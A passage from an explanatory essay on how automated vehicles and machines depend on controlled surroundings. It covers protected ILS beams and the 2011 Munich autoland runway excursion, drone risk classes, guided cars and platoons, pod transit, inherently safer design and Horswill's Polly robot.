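Regulators have since added intermediate steps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC & GM to Authority, Organisation and Operations Requirements for Aerodromes* (2022) defines a special Category I approach, with a decision height as low as 150 feet and a visual range of 400 metres, and a special Category II approach for runways that lack some of the usual equipment. Both need special authorisation.

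### What the airport has to provide

The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO (1974), remarked that early work on all-weather landing had concentrated on the guidance beams. The airport's surroundings and the aircraft's flight controls were just as important, but engineers had documented them less well.

The ground in front of the runway is one example, because a radio altimeter measures height above whatever lies directly below. If an aircraft crosses a ditch 5 metres deep just before the threshold, where the landing surface begins, the reading is 5 metres too high and the flare may start late. Airports with Category II and III runways therefore survey the approach terrain, and operators check that their autopilots work safely over it.

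The beams need approval and monitoring. Munich's new localizer was installed in May 2010 and had technical clearance for Category I by the end of that month, but Category II and III operations could not begin until August. Sensors check the signal at the antennas. For Category II and III, a far-field monitor, typically some kilometres from the antennas near the start of the runway, must also check whether the signal has been distorted over that distance. If the monitors detect a lasting fault, the system shuts down or switches to a spare transmitter.

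A large metal object in front of a transmitter, such as a taxiing airliner, can distort the signal however good the transmitter is, so airports keep such objects away. The critical area lies around the antennas, and a vehicle or aircraft there will probably make the signal unacceptable. The sensitive area lies beyond it, and traffic there may disturb the signal too much for an automatic landing or roll-out, though not necessarily for a pilot who will land by eye.

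Larger aircraft disturb the signal over a larger area. *ILS Signal Protections*, a paper on proposed changes to these rules, attributes increased protection requirements to types such as the Boeing 747 and 777 and the Airbus A330 and A340. Aircraft that have just landed are a particular worry when they leave the runway near its far end, close to the localizer. The paper also extends the increased protection to Category I.

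Aircraft in the air can block the beam too, so controllers must also space take-offs and landings further apart. German rules in 2011 required this when the runway visual range fell to 600 metres or the cloud base to 200 feet. Once an arriving aircraft came within 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) of the runway, no other aircraft was allowed to distort the signals it was receiving. Under ICAO's guidance, a departing aircraft should pass over the localizer before the next arrival descends to 200 feet.

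This spacing reduces the number of flights a runway can handle, so controllers relax it as soon as the weather allows. Pilots can still land automatically after that, but controllers no longer protect the beam.

### Munich, 3 November 2011

Fog covered Munich that morning, and the airport used Category II and III procedures until about 11:00. By noon, visibility had reached 2 kilometres and the cloud base was at 300 feet. Controllers had gone back to Category I spacing and were working through a queue of delayed departures.

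A Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was arriving from Manchester with 147 passengers. The captain, an instructor with more than 12,000 flying hours, chose an automatic landing. The airline recommended one whenever the cloud base was at or below 500 feet or the visibility was 2 kilometres or less. The crew didn't tell the controllers, and no rule required them to.

When the 777 was 2.9 nautical miles from the runway, a much smaller BAE 146-RJ85 taxied onto it, and the events that followed took less than two minutes.

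| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:08:13 | The RJ85 begins its take-off run, with the 777 about 2.1 nautical miles from the runway |
| 12:09:02 | At about 110 feet, the 777 begins to receive an irregular localizer signal |
| 12:09:09 | The 777 crosses the start of the runway at 50 feet |
| 12:09:15 | The RJ85 passes the far end of the runway at about 380 feet |
| 12:09:16 | The 777's left main wheels touch down |
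| 12:09:18 | The captain starts to press the right rudder pedal, with the autopilot still engaged |
| 12:09:23 | The 777 runs off the left side of the runway |
| 12:09:26 | The autopilot disengages because of the force on the pedals |
| 12:09:29 | The RJ85 flies over the localizer antennas |
| 12:09:51 | The 777 comes to rest on the grass to the right of the runway |

The 777 veered as far as 40 metres left of the centreline, then swung back and crossed the runway at 71 knots (about 130 km/h). Nobody was hurt, and the only damage the BFU lists is to some crops. The weather had been dry for a long time, so the wheels didn't sink far into the ground.

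The RJ85 had distorted the localizer signal as it climbed away. It had started from a taxiway partway along the runway and climbed relatively slowly, so it was lower in front of the antennas than earlier departures had been. Under ICAO's guidance for low visibility, it should have passed the antennas before the 777 reached 200 feet, but it passed them roughly half a minute too late.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the environment assumption that failed was that the two tones are equal along the runway's centreline. The airport had made this true through careful installation and kept it true in fog by restricting traffic. At noon, departing aircraft were still waiting at the holding points meant for fog, well back from the runway, and the protected areas on the ground were clear. But controllers were no longer enforcing the wider spacing between departures and arrivals.

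Category I spacing was reasonable for a Category I landing. European guidance accepted brief distortions of the beam by departing aircraft because pilots making a Category I landing must see the runway by 200 feet and can then land by eye. The 777's crew, however, used the beam down to the ground and along the runway. Neither the crew nor the controller broke a spacing rule, but they relied on different assumptions about the beam.

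The automation largely did what its designers intended. When the signal showed the 777 to the right of the beam, the autopilot steered left. All three antennas received the same distorted signal, so the channels agreed and voting between them could not reject it. Calculations that assume independent failures didn't apply, because a single cause outside the aircraft had affected all three channels. The ground monitors missed the distortion because it was so brief. The 777 also had an interference monitor that can make the autopilot ignore a bad beam and hold its attitude for a while, but this time the autopilot followed the beam.

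The captain had planned to respond to any trouble with an automatic go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away at the press of a button. He noticed the left bank at about 30 feet. Sounds on the cockpit voice recorder suggest that he pressed the button just as the left wheels touched. Boeing's design disables the go-around mode when the calculated gear height is below 2 feet and a main wheel carries weight, so the button had no effect. The pilots expected the aircraft to climb during the perhaps six seconds they had to disconnect the autopilot and land manually.

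The airline's training manual warned of sudden movements at low height when nobody was protecting the beam, and the airline had circulated an Australian safety notice on the subject that year. The BFU still found a systemic cause in the airline's operations manual, which recommended automatic landings based on the weather without requiring crews to consider conditions on the ground.

According to the air navigation service, the controller would have held the RJ85 back if he had known of the crew's plan. BFU thought that crews everywhere should announce automatic landings when low-visibility procedures aren't in force. In the United States, if a crew does so in good weather and the controller won't be protecting the area, FAA's *Precision Approach Critical Area* rule requires the controller to promptly tell them "ILS critical area not protected". The area stays unprotected, but the pilots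 at least learn that they may have to take over.

Unlike a fence, the beam gave the 777's crew nothing to inspect. They could only ask the controller whether it would stay clear.

### Drones and segregated airspace

European drone rules turn the same reasoning into a procedure. Operators can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for the rules on ordinary small drones but not risky enough to need the certification regime used for carrying people. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, wrote SORA, and the current version is *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). EASA adopted that version in September 2025 and included it in the June 2026 revision of its *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

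SORA is meant to keep deaths on the ground below one per million flight hours. The target for collisions with crewed aircraft is fewer than one per 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. Operators classify the flight, and the class determines how much evidence they need. They don't have to prove the target rates directly.

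EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the tables needed to work through an example, such as a drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second, flying beyond its pilot's sight over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre.

The ground-risk step combines the drone's size and speed with the number of people below, which gives class 6 for this flight. The air-risk step estimates how often the drone would meet a crewed aircraft and assigns a class from a to d. If the airspace is class c, meaning a moderate likelihood, the two classes together give an assurance level of V on a scale from I to VI.

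The operator can lower the ground-risk class to 1 by flying only over areas where it has kept out everyone not involved in the operation. It can also ask the authorities for segregated airspace, which is closed to other aircraft during the operation and normally puts the air risk in class a. The assurance levels for the same drone are then as follows:

| | Ordinary airspace (class c) | Segregated airspace (class a) |
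|---|---|---|
| Suburb below (class 6) | V | V |
| Controlled ground below (class 1) | IV | I |

If the operator closes only the airspace, the level stays at V, because the drone can still fall on people. If the operator clears only the ground, the level drops to IV. The operator must do both to reach level I, because the worse of the two risks largely determines the level.

SORA requires much more evidence at level V than at level I. It sets 17 safety objectives in areas such as design, maintenance and crew training. At level V, the operator has to meet 15 of them to a high standard and 2 to a medium one. At level I, it has to meet only a low standard for 8 and needn't show compliance with the other 9. For crew training, the operator's own declaration is enough at level I, while at level V the authority approves the syllabus and checks the crew's competence.

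Restricting the airspace also removes a perception task. In class c the operator needs a medium-standard means of detecting and avoiding crewed aircraft, such as an onboard system, but in class a it needs none. Airspace can be class a because it is segregated from other aircraft or because very few fly there, as in parts of northern Sweden, which EASA gives as an example.

The operator still needs to keep the drone inside its boundary. Suppose the cleared field lies next to a city district with 5,000 to 50,000 people per square kilometre. A level I drone of this size needs medium-strength containment, even if the city's buildings would shelter people from a crash. A level V drone would need only low-strength containment, because its operator has provided much more evidence that it will stay under control. If more than 400,000 people gather outdoors within a kilometre, the level I flight falls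 outside SORA.

These levels are agreed conventions based on expert judgement, so the step from V to I doesn't measure a fall in accidents. They also depend on assumptions that somebody has to keep true. EASA makes the operator fully responsible for keeping people out of a controlled area, and warns that a special event can change how many aircraft are nearby. Segregating airspace also stops other pilots from using it. *Annex C*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, limits temporary danger areas, one way of closing airspace, to six months in most cases and twelve at most.

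### Garmin Autoland

Airspace can't be closed in advance for an emergency. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, can take control, choose an airport, fly there and land. It was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure on leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft, carrying two pilots and no passengers, landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

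Early reports described a pilot who could no longer fly, and the title of AVweb's article, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, still reflects this. AVweb later added an update that called the activation a conscious decision by the crew. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* gives a slightly different sequence, in which the system took over after the pressure fell and the pilots put on oxygen masks and left it engaged. In both accounts, the pilots were apparently conscious and chose to let the system land the plane.

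The aircraft transmitted its emergency and its intention to land to air traffic control. Flight-tracking enthusiasts also picked up the general emergency code, 7700, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. Such messages give controllers time to redirect other traffic and give pilots near the airport time to stay clear. In *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025), the aircraft's operator thanks the airport's staff and the Denver approach controllers for their help. Fire crews from two departments also responded, according to Jalopnik's *Autoland Emergency System Sees First Practical Use As Plane Loses Pressurization* (2025).

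Autoland relies on people to clear its surroundings after an emergency has begun. That works because emergencies are rare and controllers already give them priority. It would work much less well if a dozen aircraft announced automatic emergency landings at the same airport at once. One successful landing is also weak evidence of how often the system would fail.

### What the crews contribute

Trained pilots monitor nearly all this equipment. They reject bad approaches, notice odd readings and disconnect autopilots. The accident rate for airliners depends on their work and that of controllers, mechanics and regulators, as well as on protected airspace, so it can't be used to measure how much the airspace constraints achieve on their own.

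The lowest landing categories come closer to separating the two. At a visual range of 75 metres and the 777's touchdown speed of 132 knots, pilots can see about 1.1 seconds ahead. They can monitor their instruments and abandon the landing, but they can hardly steer by what they see outside. In those last seconds the landing depends mostly on the autopilot and a clear beam. But the crew has already decided whether the aircraft, the weather and the runway are fit for the attempt.

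The Munich case suggests that pilots can't be relied on to make up for a missing constraint. Both pilots were qualified and rested, and they could see the runway after descending out of cloud, but they couldn't keep the aircraft on it. This is only one case, though, and investigators don't usually publish a report when pilots disconnect the autopilot at 100 feet and land normally.

A better comparison may be possible with ordinary flights. Airlines often make automatic landings in good weather for training, maintenance or reliability checks, and the same crews and aircraft also land in fog with full protection. Researchers could count how often pilots have to take over in each case, allowing for how much more they can see in good weather. This would measure the effect of keeping the beam clear, but it wouldn't show how an airliner would fare with nobody in the cockpit, since both groups of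 landings would have pilots on board. BFU mentions that several operators have reported disturbed beams during unprotected automatic landings, but it gives no rates.

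## Cars and pods guided by the road since the 1950s

A road can guide a car much as a localizer beam guides an airliner, with a signal that marks the line to follow. Because a car stays close to the ground, the signal can come from a wire buried in the lane. Engineers steered cars this way around 1960, when no computer could find a lane in a camera image.

### Following a cable

An alternating current in a wire produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in any coil nearby. The voltage drops as the coil moves away. *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, by Zworykin and Flory, describes how the American electronics company RCA used this effect to steer a car. A cable runs down the centre of the lane, and the car carries a pickup coil on each side. The coils' voltages oppose each other, so they cancel when the car is centred. If the car drifts to the right, the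 left coil moves closer to the cable and the right coil moves away. The difference between the voltages operates the power steering and turns the car back.

For a coil whose axis lies across the lane, the signal is proportional to

h / (h² + x²),

where h is the coil's height above the cable and x its sideways distance from it. Suppose both coils are 30 centimetres above the cable and 30 centimetres from the car's centreline. If the car drifts 5 centimetres to the right, the left signal rises by about 18 per cent and the right one falls by about 15 per cent. A controller can turn the front wheels left in proportion to the difference, the same kind of feedback that kept Wiley Post's wings level.

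The cable does not keep cars apart, so RCA also buried a row of wire loops in the lane, each about the size of a car. Any passing car, even one without special equipment, changes a loop's inductance, and a roadside circuit then switches on radio antennas for some distance behind the car. An equipped car that follows too closely picks up this "flying tail" and slows down. The tail works like an occupied block on a railway, except that it moves with the car.

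RCA and Nebraska's roads department demonstrated the system in 1957 at an intersection near Lincoln. Zworykin and Flory give the test road's length as 300 feet (about 90 metres). The Henry Ford's museum record, *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, gives 400 feet and adds that General Motors took part. In the second part of Zworykin and Flory's paper, L. N. Ress, Nebraska's state engineer, reports that in an earlier test at the same site a loop counted 41,039 vehicles over 101 days, which agreed to 97.1 per cent with an ordinary hose counter. An error of about three cars in a hundred is acceptable in a traffic survey but not in a system that prevents collisions. However, Ress blamed a badly balanced circuit, and a car would pass over many loops in succession, so the system would have more than one chance to detect it. The museum says RCA's system was too expensive for practical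 use.

Britain's Road Research Laboratory concentrated on steering. It chose a 1960 Citroën DS19 because the car's high-pressure hydraulics already worked the steering, brakes and gear-change, according to the Science Museum's *Citroen type DS19 automatically guided motor car*. *The automatic steering of vehicles* (Cardew, 1970) puts the cable current at 5 kilohertz. At first the driver still had to work the pedals and gears, according to *Test Of Robot Car*, a 1961 press report on Papers Past. The car could apparently follow the cable at 80 miles an hour (about 130 km/h), even around curves, according to *Self-guided cars* (Rooney, 2009).

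A curator says in Classic & Sports Car's *Self-driving Citroën DS* that the laboratory intended its system for motorways and trunk roads, and expected people to keep driving in towns and on minor roads. Highway engineers had already removed much of the difficulty from the roads it chose. Rooney writes that one of its reports predicted every vehicle on Britain's major roads would be automated by 2010. The laboratory's engineers laid nine miles of cable under the new M4 motorway near Reading for longer trials, but abandoned it once the motorway opened.

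Steering by a buried cable also depends on the two signals balancing directly above it. Steel reinforcement in the road can distort the field and shift the balance point sideways. Parsons and Zhang (1988), in *Lateral Guidance System Requirements Definition*, report tests in which a one-cable system performed reasonably well on a highway with symmetrical reinforcement but failed completely where the steel was asymmetrical. The steering would then follow a false centreline, much as the 777 at Munich followed a bent beam. A sensor with 20 coils reduced the error, but it had to hang low across the front of the vehicle. A single break in the cable could also disable the whole route.

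Parsons and Zhang saw advantages in a row of separate magnets. The magnets need no power, damage to one affects only its own spot, and a road crew can lay a temporary row around a work site. Steel reinforcement in the road also disturbs their field less, because there is no alternating current to induce currents in the steel.

### San Diego, August 1997

The largest trial of magnets was part of an American programme that Congress started in 1991 by asking for a fully automated road or test track by 1997. The Department of Transportation gave the work to a consortium of nine organizations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and PATH, a joint research programme of the University of California and the state's transport department. In August 1997 the consortium demonstrated its vehicles on about 12 kilometres of Interstate 15 near San Diego.

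California PATH provided eight Buick LeSabres, which drove in a close line called a platoon. According to its *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, magnets lay 4 feet (1.2 metres) apart along the middle of the lane, and sensors under both bumpers measured the car's distance from them. The steering kept the car within 3 inches (about 8 centimetres) of the centre. Some magnets had their north pole upwards and others their south pole, forming a code that the car could read. The code indicated when a bend was coming, so the car could begin to steer in time without having to see it.

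Each car measured the gap ahead by radar and received the speed and acceleration of the car in front and of the platoon's leader by radio. The speed controller updated the throttle and brakes 50 times a second. The cars kept a gap of 6.5 metres at every speed, to within 10 centimetres while cruising and 20 while speeding up or slowing down.

Such short gaps are meant to fit more cars into a lane. A platoon of eight LeSabres, each about 5.1 metres long, takes up about 146 metres, including the seven gaps between the cars and PATH's safety distance of 60 metres to the next platoon. At 65 miles an hour (105 km/h), one platoon passes every five seconds, or about 5,700 cars an hour. PATH subtracted a quarter to allow for cars entering and leaving, which left 4,300. A lane of ordinary drivers carries about 2,000 cars an hour at that speed.

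PATH also claimed that close spacing made driving safer. When cars travel close together at nearly the same speed, one that brakes too weakly hits the car ahead before their speeds differ much. For example, the car in front might brake from 105 km/h at 8 metres per second squared, while the one behind responds at once but manages only 5.

| Gap before braking | Difference in speed when they touch |
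|---|---|
| 2 m | About 12 km/h |
| 6.5 m | About 22 km/h |
| 20 m | About 39 km/h |
| 60 m | They don't touch |

This is why the design combines very short gaps with very long ones. The design also assumes that the car ahead slows only by braking. If that car hits a fallen load and stops dead, the cars behind run into it at close to full speed.

The test road was very different from an ordinary freeway. The cars used car-pool lanes with no entrances or exits along the way, and the organizers kept public traffic out during the runs. One car left the platoon, cruised for a mile in the other lane and rejoined at the back. If a car's radio failed, the software widened some gaps to as much as 15 metres. If a throttle, brake or steering actuator failed, the car alerted its driver to intervene.

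The platoon was one of seven demonstrations, which also included a bus and a tractor-trailer, according to Laser Focus World's *Cars drive themselves at automated highway demo*. Carnegie Mellon led one called Free Agent, whose vehicles found the lane with cameras. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997) list vision-based road following, obstacle detection, and mixed automated and manual driving among the functions consortium members showed. Some of the cars had inch-wide video cameras on their rear-view mirrors, according to *World's First Automated Highway Debut* (1997).

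### Dedicated lanes or mixed traffic

The consortium was therefore showing two incompatible plans, one in which automated cars had lanes to themselves and one in which they shared the road with all other traffic. Zworykin and Flory had already concluded in the 1950s that equipped and unequipped cars had to mix freely at every stage, because they thought it impossible to convert thousands of miles of road and tens of millions of vehicles at once.

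But the consortium's early results suggested that automated cars needed dedicated lanes, both for safety and to carry as much traffic as possible, according to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an independent review of the programme. If a human driver pulls into a 6.5-metre gap in a platoon, his car sends no radio messages and he may brake at any time. The cars around him then have to fall back to ordinary distances, which removes most of the extra capacity.

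The state and local officials who would have had to provide the lanes doubted that they could pay for facilities that only automated vehicles could use, or defend them politically. Converting an existing lane would also leave most drivers in worse congestion beside a half-empty lane until enough cars were equipped to use it. By PATH's figures, a freeway with four lanes in each direction carries about 8,000 cars an hour each way. If one of the four lanes is converted, the other three carry 6,000, so at least 2,000 cars an hour, a quarter of the traffic, must be equipped to restore the old total. At 4,300 cars an hour in the automated lane, the freeway would carry 10,300, but 42 per cent of the cars would need the equipment. Building a new lane avoids the initial loss of capacity, if there is room and money for one.

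Environmentalists and planners whom the consortium consulted worried that more capacity would increase travel, emissions and energy use and change how cities grew. Others expected new jams where automated roads met ordinary ones. Some safety experts expected little benefit from automating urban freeways because relatively few of the most serious crashes happen there.

Car manufacturers, their suppliers and insurers worried about liability. A crash in a platoon might involve a magnet the state had installed, a radio message from another maker's car and a driver who had been told to let go of the wheel. The manufacturers and insurers questioned whether anyone had examined such cases well enough to justify moving quickly.

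Automated cars that drive in mixed traffic avoid the problem of the empty lane, because the first buyer can use one on existing roads. But they have to recognize and predict everything that a dedicated lane would keep out.

The Department of Transportation began to rethink the programme in late 1996, before the demonstration, and announced in December 1997 that it would withdraw its funding. It preferred products that could reach drivers within about ten years, such as collision warnings. The law that had authorized the research expired that autumn, and the gap in funding that followed hastened the decision. The Transportation Research Board agreed with the decision. Its committee thought that nobody could have settled on a specification for a national system in the seven years allowed, and that the consortium could not properly evaluate an idea while also promoting it. Committee members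 disagreed about whether automated highways would ever be worthwhile.

They didn't set out to judge the technology, and they didn't conclude that it had failed. But they noted that the consortium had designed the demonstration more to display the vehicles than to assess them. According to LAist, the fleet drove 8,000 miles over the four days. Even without a single fault, so short a run provides very little evidence about how often a platoon would crash.

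### Three systems on their own guideways

A few places did get small, automatic, rubber-tyred vehicles that ran on tracks reserved for them. They resemble airport people movers, but some run on demand and take passengers straight to their destination, an arrangement called personal rapid transit.

| | Morgantown, West Virginia | ParkShuttle, near Rotterdam | Heathrow pods, London |
|---|---|---|---|
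| Opened | 1975 | 1999, with a new version in 2005 | 2011 |
| Route | 5.8 km, five stations | 1.8 km, five stops | 3.9 km, from a car park to Terminal 5 |
| Vehicles | About 70, for up to 20 people | 6, for up to 24 people | 21, with four seats each |
| Steering | A sensing arm follows the side of the guideway | Magnets in the road, with distance from the wheels | Lasers measure the distance to the guideway's edge |

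All three still carry passengers. Morgantown links the campuses of West Virginia University with the town centre and carries about 16,000 people on a typical day. The ParkShuttle runs between a metro station and a business park, and carried about 1,200 people a day in 2018. Heathrow's pods have only 84 seats in total.

The pods' steering is simple because they follow the guideway's walls. In the mechanical version Parsons and Zhang describe, linkages steer the vehicle according to its position relative to a side wall. At a junction, the vehicle can follow either the left or the right wall, so the track needs no moving points. Rooney explains that the Heathrow pods also follow a wall, but they sense it with a laser instead of a mechanical arm and use feedback to steer.

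In December 2005, soon after the new version of the ParkShuttle opened, two empty shuttles collided. In February 2020, a boulder rolled down a hillside onto the Morgantown guideway and hit a vehicle, injuring people inside. The guideway keeps out cars and pedestrians but not falling rocks, and the vehicle couldn't have recognized a boulder. Such events are hard to turn into a safety comparison. Morgantown carries a million riders in about two months, but the ParkShuttle takes more than two years, so even a long period without an injury on the ParkShuttle would be weak evidence of safety.

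### Why so few were built

The guidance worked. Cars followed cables at motorway speed in the 1960s and magnets in 1997, and Morgantown has been running for half a century. Some problems remained, including lane changes on the British cable, but the projects that ended did so for reasons other than steering.

Cost is a better explanation, especially who pays and when. Equipped cars and equipped roads are of little use without each other, so car owners and highway departments each have reason to wait for the other. An airport or university avoids this problem because it can buy the track and vehicles together, for a route it knows people will use. Heathrow's supplier puts the price of its system at £3 million to £5 million per kilometre, including vehicles. At that rate, 3.9 kilometres would cost about £12 million to £20 million, which a large airport can afford. But passengers can only travel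 where the guideway goes, and every extension requires building more of it.

Pod systems were difficult to build even when they had a single owner. The Morgantown system opened three years late and cost three to four times the estimate. The planners of Masdar City in Abu Dhabi first intended to ban cars and move people in pods, but the line that opened in 2010 had only two stations and 1.5 kilometres of track. A transit agency near Chicago chose the suburb of Rosemont for a demonstration in 1993 and cancelled the project six years later.

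Safety rules on spacing were an obstacle as well as network cost. A Japanese consortium built a large test track for small automatic vehicles near Tokyo in the 1970s, but the government refused a licence in 1978 because the vehicles ran too close together. Railways space trains so that each can stop even if the one ahead has come to a standstill. Under the same rule, cars travelling at 105 km/h and braking at 5 metres per second squared would need about 84 metres between them. A lane would then carry about 1,200 cars an hour, fewer than it does with ordinary drivers. The extra capacity that was supposed to pay for automated lanes therefore depended on a less cautious spacing rule than railways use, which nobody had shown to be safe enough on a working highway.

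Cheaper computing also weakened the case for equipping roads to guide vehicles. In 1988, Parsons and Zhang knew of a German camera-guided vehicle that had reached 60 miles an hour, but they worried about the reliability and cost of the computers it had to carry. Computers have since become far cheaper, while a dedicated lane still requires land, concrete and political agreement. The third-generation ParkShuttle, in service since 2022, still uses the guideway, but its makers designed it so that the route could continue onto ordinary roads in mixed traffic.

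## How the principle was stated in engineering, robotics and philosophy

Most builders of guideways and fenced railways decided case by case what to keep away from their machines. From the late 1970s, writers in engineering, robotics and philosophy tried to state a general principle. They disagreed about what an engineer should remove, and they started from different examples: an explosion at a chemical works, a robot that showed visitors round a laboratory, and the kitchen dishwasher.

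### Removing the hazard

On 1 June 1974, a cloud of hot cyclohexane, a flammable solvent, escaped from a chemical works at Flixborough in eastern England and exploded, killing 28 people. Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, put most of the blame on a poorly engineered bypass pipe. They add that the accident would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane, if the liquid hadn't been above its boiling point, or if the control room had been further away.

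Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, made it a general rule that engineers should eliminate hazards where they can, instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. According to the magazine CEP (2012), he gave a lecture in 1977 titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". An article with the same title followed in 1978, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*. Engineers now call the approach inherently safer design. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) finds the same idea in prehistoric villages whose inhabitants built on high ground and so needed no dikes.

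The stock at Flixborough was large because the process was inefficient. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that only a small part of the raw material reacted on each pass, so the plant had to recirculate the rest. One alternative to a big reaction vessel is a long, thin tube, whose narrow bore limits how fast it can leak. A tube 5 centimetres across could in theory carry 20,000 tonnes a year, which for a liquid as dense as water requires a flow of only about a third of a metre per second.

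In another of his examples, the choice of chemical makes a controller's job easier, as a fence does. Waterworks can adjust the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid, but a faulty dosing system may add too much. If they use carbon dioxide instead, the surplus doesn't dissolve, so even a faulty system can't overdose the water.

Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, sorts protective measures into four kinds, listed below in the order of reliability he usually expects. The lawn mower examples are his, and the transport cases come from earlier sections.

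| Kind of measure | On a lawn mower | In transport |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: removes or shrinks the hazard | A string trimmer instead of a blade | A shuttle that travels at 15 km/h instead of 50 |
| Passive: works just by being there | The deck that covers the blade | A fence or a viaduct |
| Active: detects something and responds | A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go | Sensors that stop a train when someone falls onto the track |
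| Procedural: depends on people | Safety shoes and glasses | Controllers who keep aircraft out of a landing beam |

The slower shuttle carries only 9 per cent of the energy. A train behind a fence still carries all its energy, so by this classification the fence isn't inherently safer. Kletz makes the same point about fire insulation, because it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to replace it. A fence does reduce people's exposure to the hazard, which The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* (2022) includes among the aims of inherently safer design. But a fence needs maintenance, while leaving cyclohexane out of a plant removes its hazard without any upkeep.

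A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. If a plant replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with high-pressure carbon dioxide, the solvent can no longer burn or poison workers, but the equipment can burst. Hendershot also describes early car air bags, which sometimes killed children and small adults in collisions that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them. Any change to a system, including adding a fence, can create a hazard, so engineers have to repeat the hazard analysis after every change.

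Kletz had expected companies to adopt such designs faster than they did. A compact rotating distillation unit could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but very few were in use. The equipment was a small part of a project's budget, and the project manager would have to answer for any delay. Kletz suggested that the company as a whole should cover the risk of the first one or two units.

### Complex interactions and tight coupling

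While Kletz focused on how much dangerous material a system contained, the American sociologist Charles Perrow asked how its parts affect each other. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called interactions complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't intend and the operators can't readily see. He called coupling tight when one step follows another so closely that nobody has time to stop and think. In a system with complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures will occasionally combine faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system. He classed nuclear power stations as complex and tightly coupled, railways as tightly coupled but much simpler, and universities as complex but loosely coupled.

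Perrow and Kletz both wrote about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Perrow emphasized that the operators faced several small failures at once, including a relief valve that had stuck open while their indicator suggested it was closed. Kletz focused on the layout. The reactor core sat only a little below the steam generators, and loops in the pipework filled with steam, so water couldn't circulate by convection when the pumps stopped. In newer layouts, convection can carry away 25 per cent of the heat produced at full power, which is more than enough for a reactor that has just shut down, since it usually produces about 6 per cent. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power, while Kletz thought that better pipework would help.

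Kletz and Perrow agreed that safety equipment can cause trouble. Kletz wanted engineers to remove all unnecessary equipment, hazardous or not, because each extra part can fail or be misused. Perrow worried that safety devices add interactions of their own. The train that ran backwards at Yokohama fits both accounts, because the same broken wire sent it the wrong way and disabled the device meant to detect backward running.

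Perrow's two properties also show the limits of a closed environment. It removes interactions between the machine and outsiders but not those within the machine, and it may encourage designers to couple things more tightly. The eight cars at San Diego could follow each other at 6.5 metres only because no other traffic used their lanes.

### A robot that relied on its carpet

In the early 1990s, Ian Horswill developed a method for working out what a machine gains from each fact about its surroundings. *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* applies the method to Polly, a robot that steered by camera and gave simple tours of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

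Polly had to turn towards whichever side had more free floor. A common way to find free floor is stereo vision. A program matches features between the images from two cameras, calculates each feature's distance from how far it shifts between the images, and builds a map of everything in view. This takes a lot of computing, and the laboratory's plain carpet has no features to match. A programmer can make the system treat blank areas as flat, but then stereo vision also depends on an assumption about the building.

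Horswill replaces the stereo system in three steps.

1. Polly only has to compare left with right, so it needs no distances in metres. Any quantity that always increases with distance will do.
2. If every obstacle rests on a flat floor, its height in the image is such a quantity. The robot then needs only a way to tell obstacles from floor.
3. If the carpet is plain and the obstacles have visible texture, a simple texture detector can tell them apart.

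The resulting program scans each column of the image from the bottom up until it meets texture. Polly then turns towards the side where the strips of plain carpet are tallest. A cheap personal computer of the time could run the program fast enough to steer the robot.

The second step follows from similar triangles. Suppose a level camera stands at height h and has a focal length f, measured in pixels. The line from the camera to a floor point at distance d drops by h over that distance. Over the length f, it drops by

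fh / d,

which is how many pixels below the horizon the point appears. With h = 0.5 metres and f = 500 pixels, the calculation is 250 divided by the distance in metres.

| Distance to the floor point | Pixels below the horizon | Error in the distance if the count is one pixel too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 250 | 0.4 cm |
| 2 m | 125 | 1.6 cm |
| 5 m | 50 | 10 cm |
| 10 m | 25 | 42 cm |

The measurement is most precise at short range, where a robot needs it most. (Polly's camera pointed slightly downwards, but Horswill proves that height in the image still increases with distance.)

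The second step fails for a low table. Suppose its thin top is 40 centimetres above the floor, its front edge is 1 metre away and its legs are set well back. The edge is only 10 centimetres lower than the camera, so it appears 500 × 0.1 / 1 = 50 pixels below the horizon. If only carpet is visible beneath the edge, the program treats the table as an obstacle 5 metres away, and the robot may drive into it.

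The third step fails on a patterned floor. If a dark stripe crosses the carpet 1 metre ahead, the program finds texture 250 pixels below the horizon and reports an obstacle where there is none. If the pattern covers the whole floor, no direction looks free. A very fine weave causes no trouble if the detector responds only to coarser markings. The stripe wastes time by making the robot turn away from empty floor, but the table can cause a collision. So can a box of exactly the carpet's shade, because the detector can't pick it up.

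Horswill calls two mechanisms conditionally equivalent, given a constraint C, if they behave alike in every environment where C holds. A mechanism's habitat, H, is the set of environments in which it works. If a chain of such replacements leads from a general mechanism g to a simple one s, with constraints C₁ to Cₙ along the way, then

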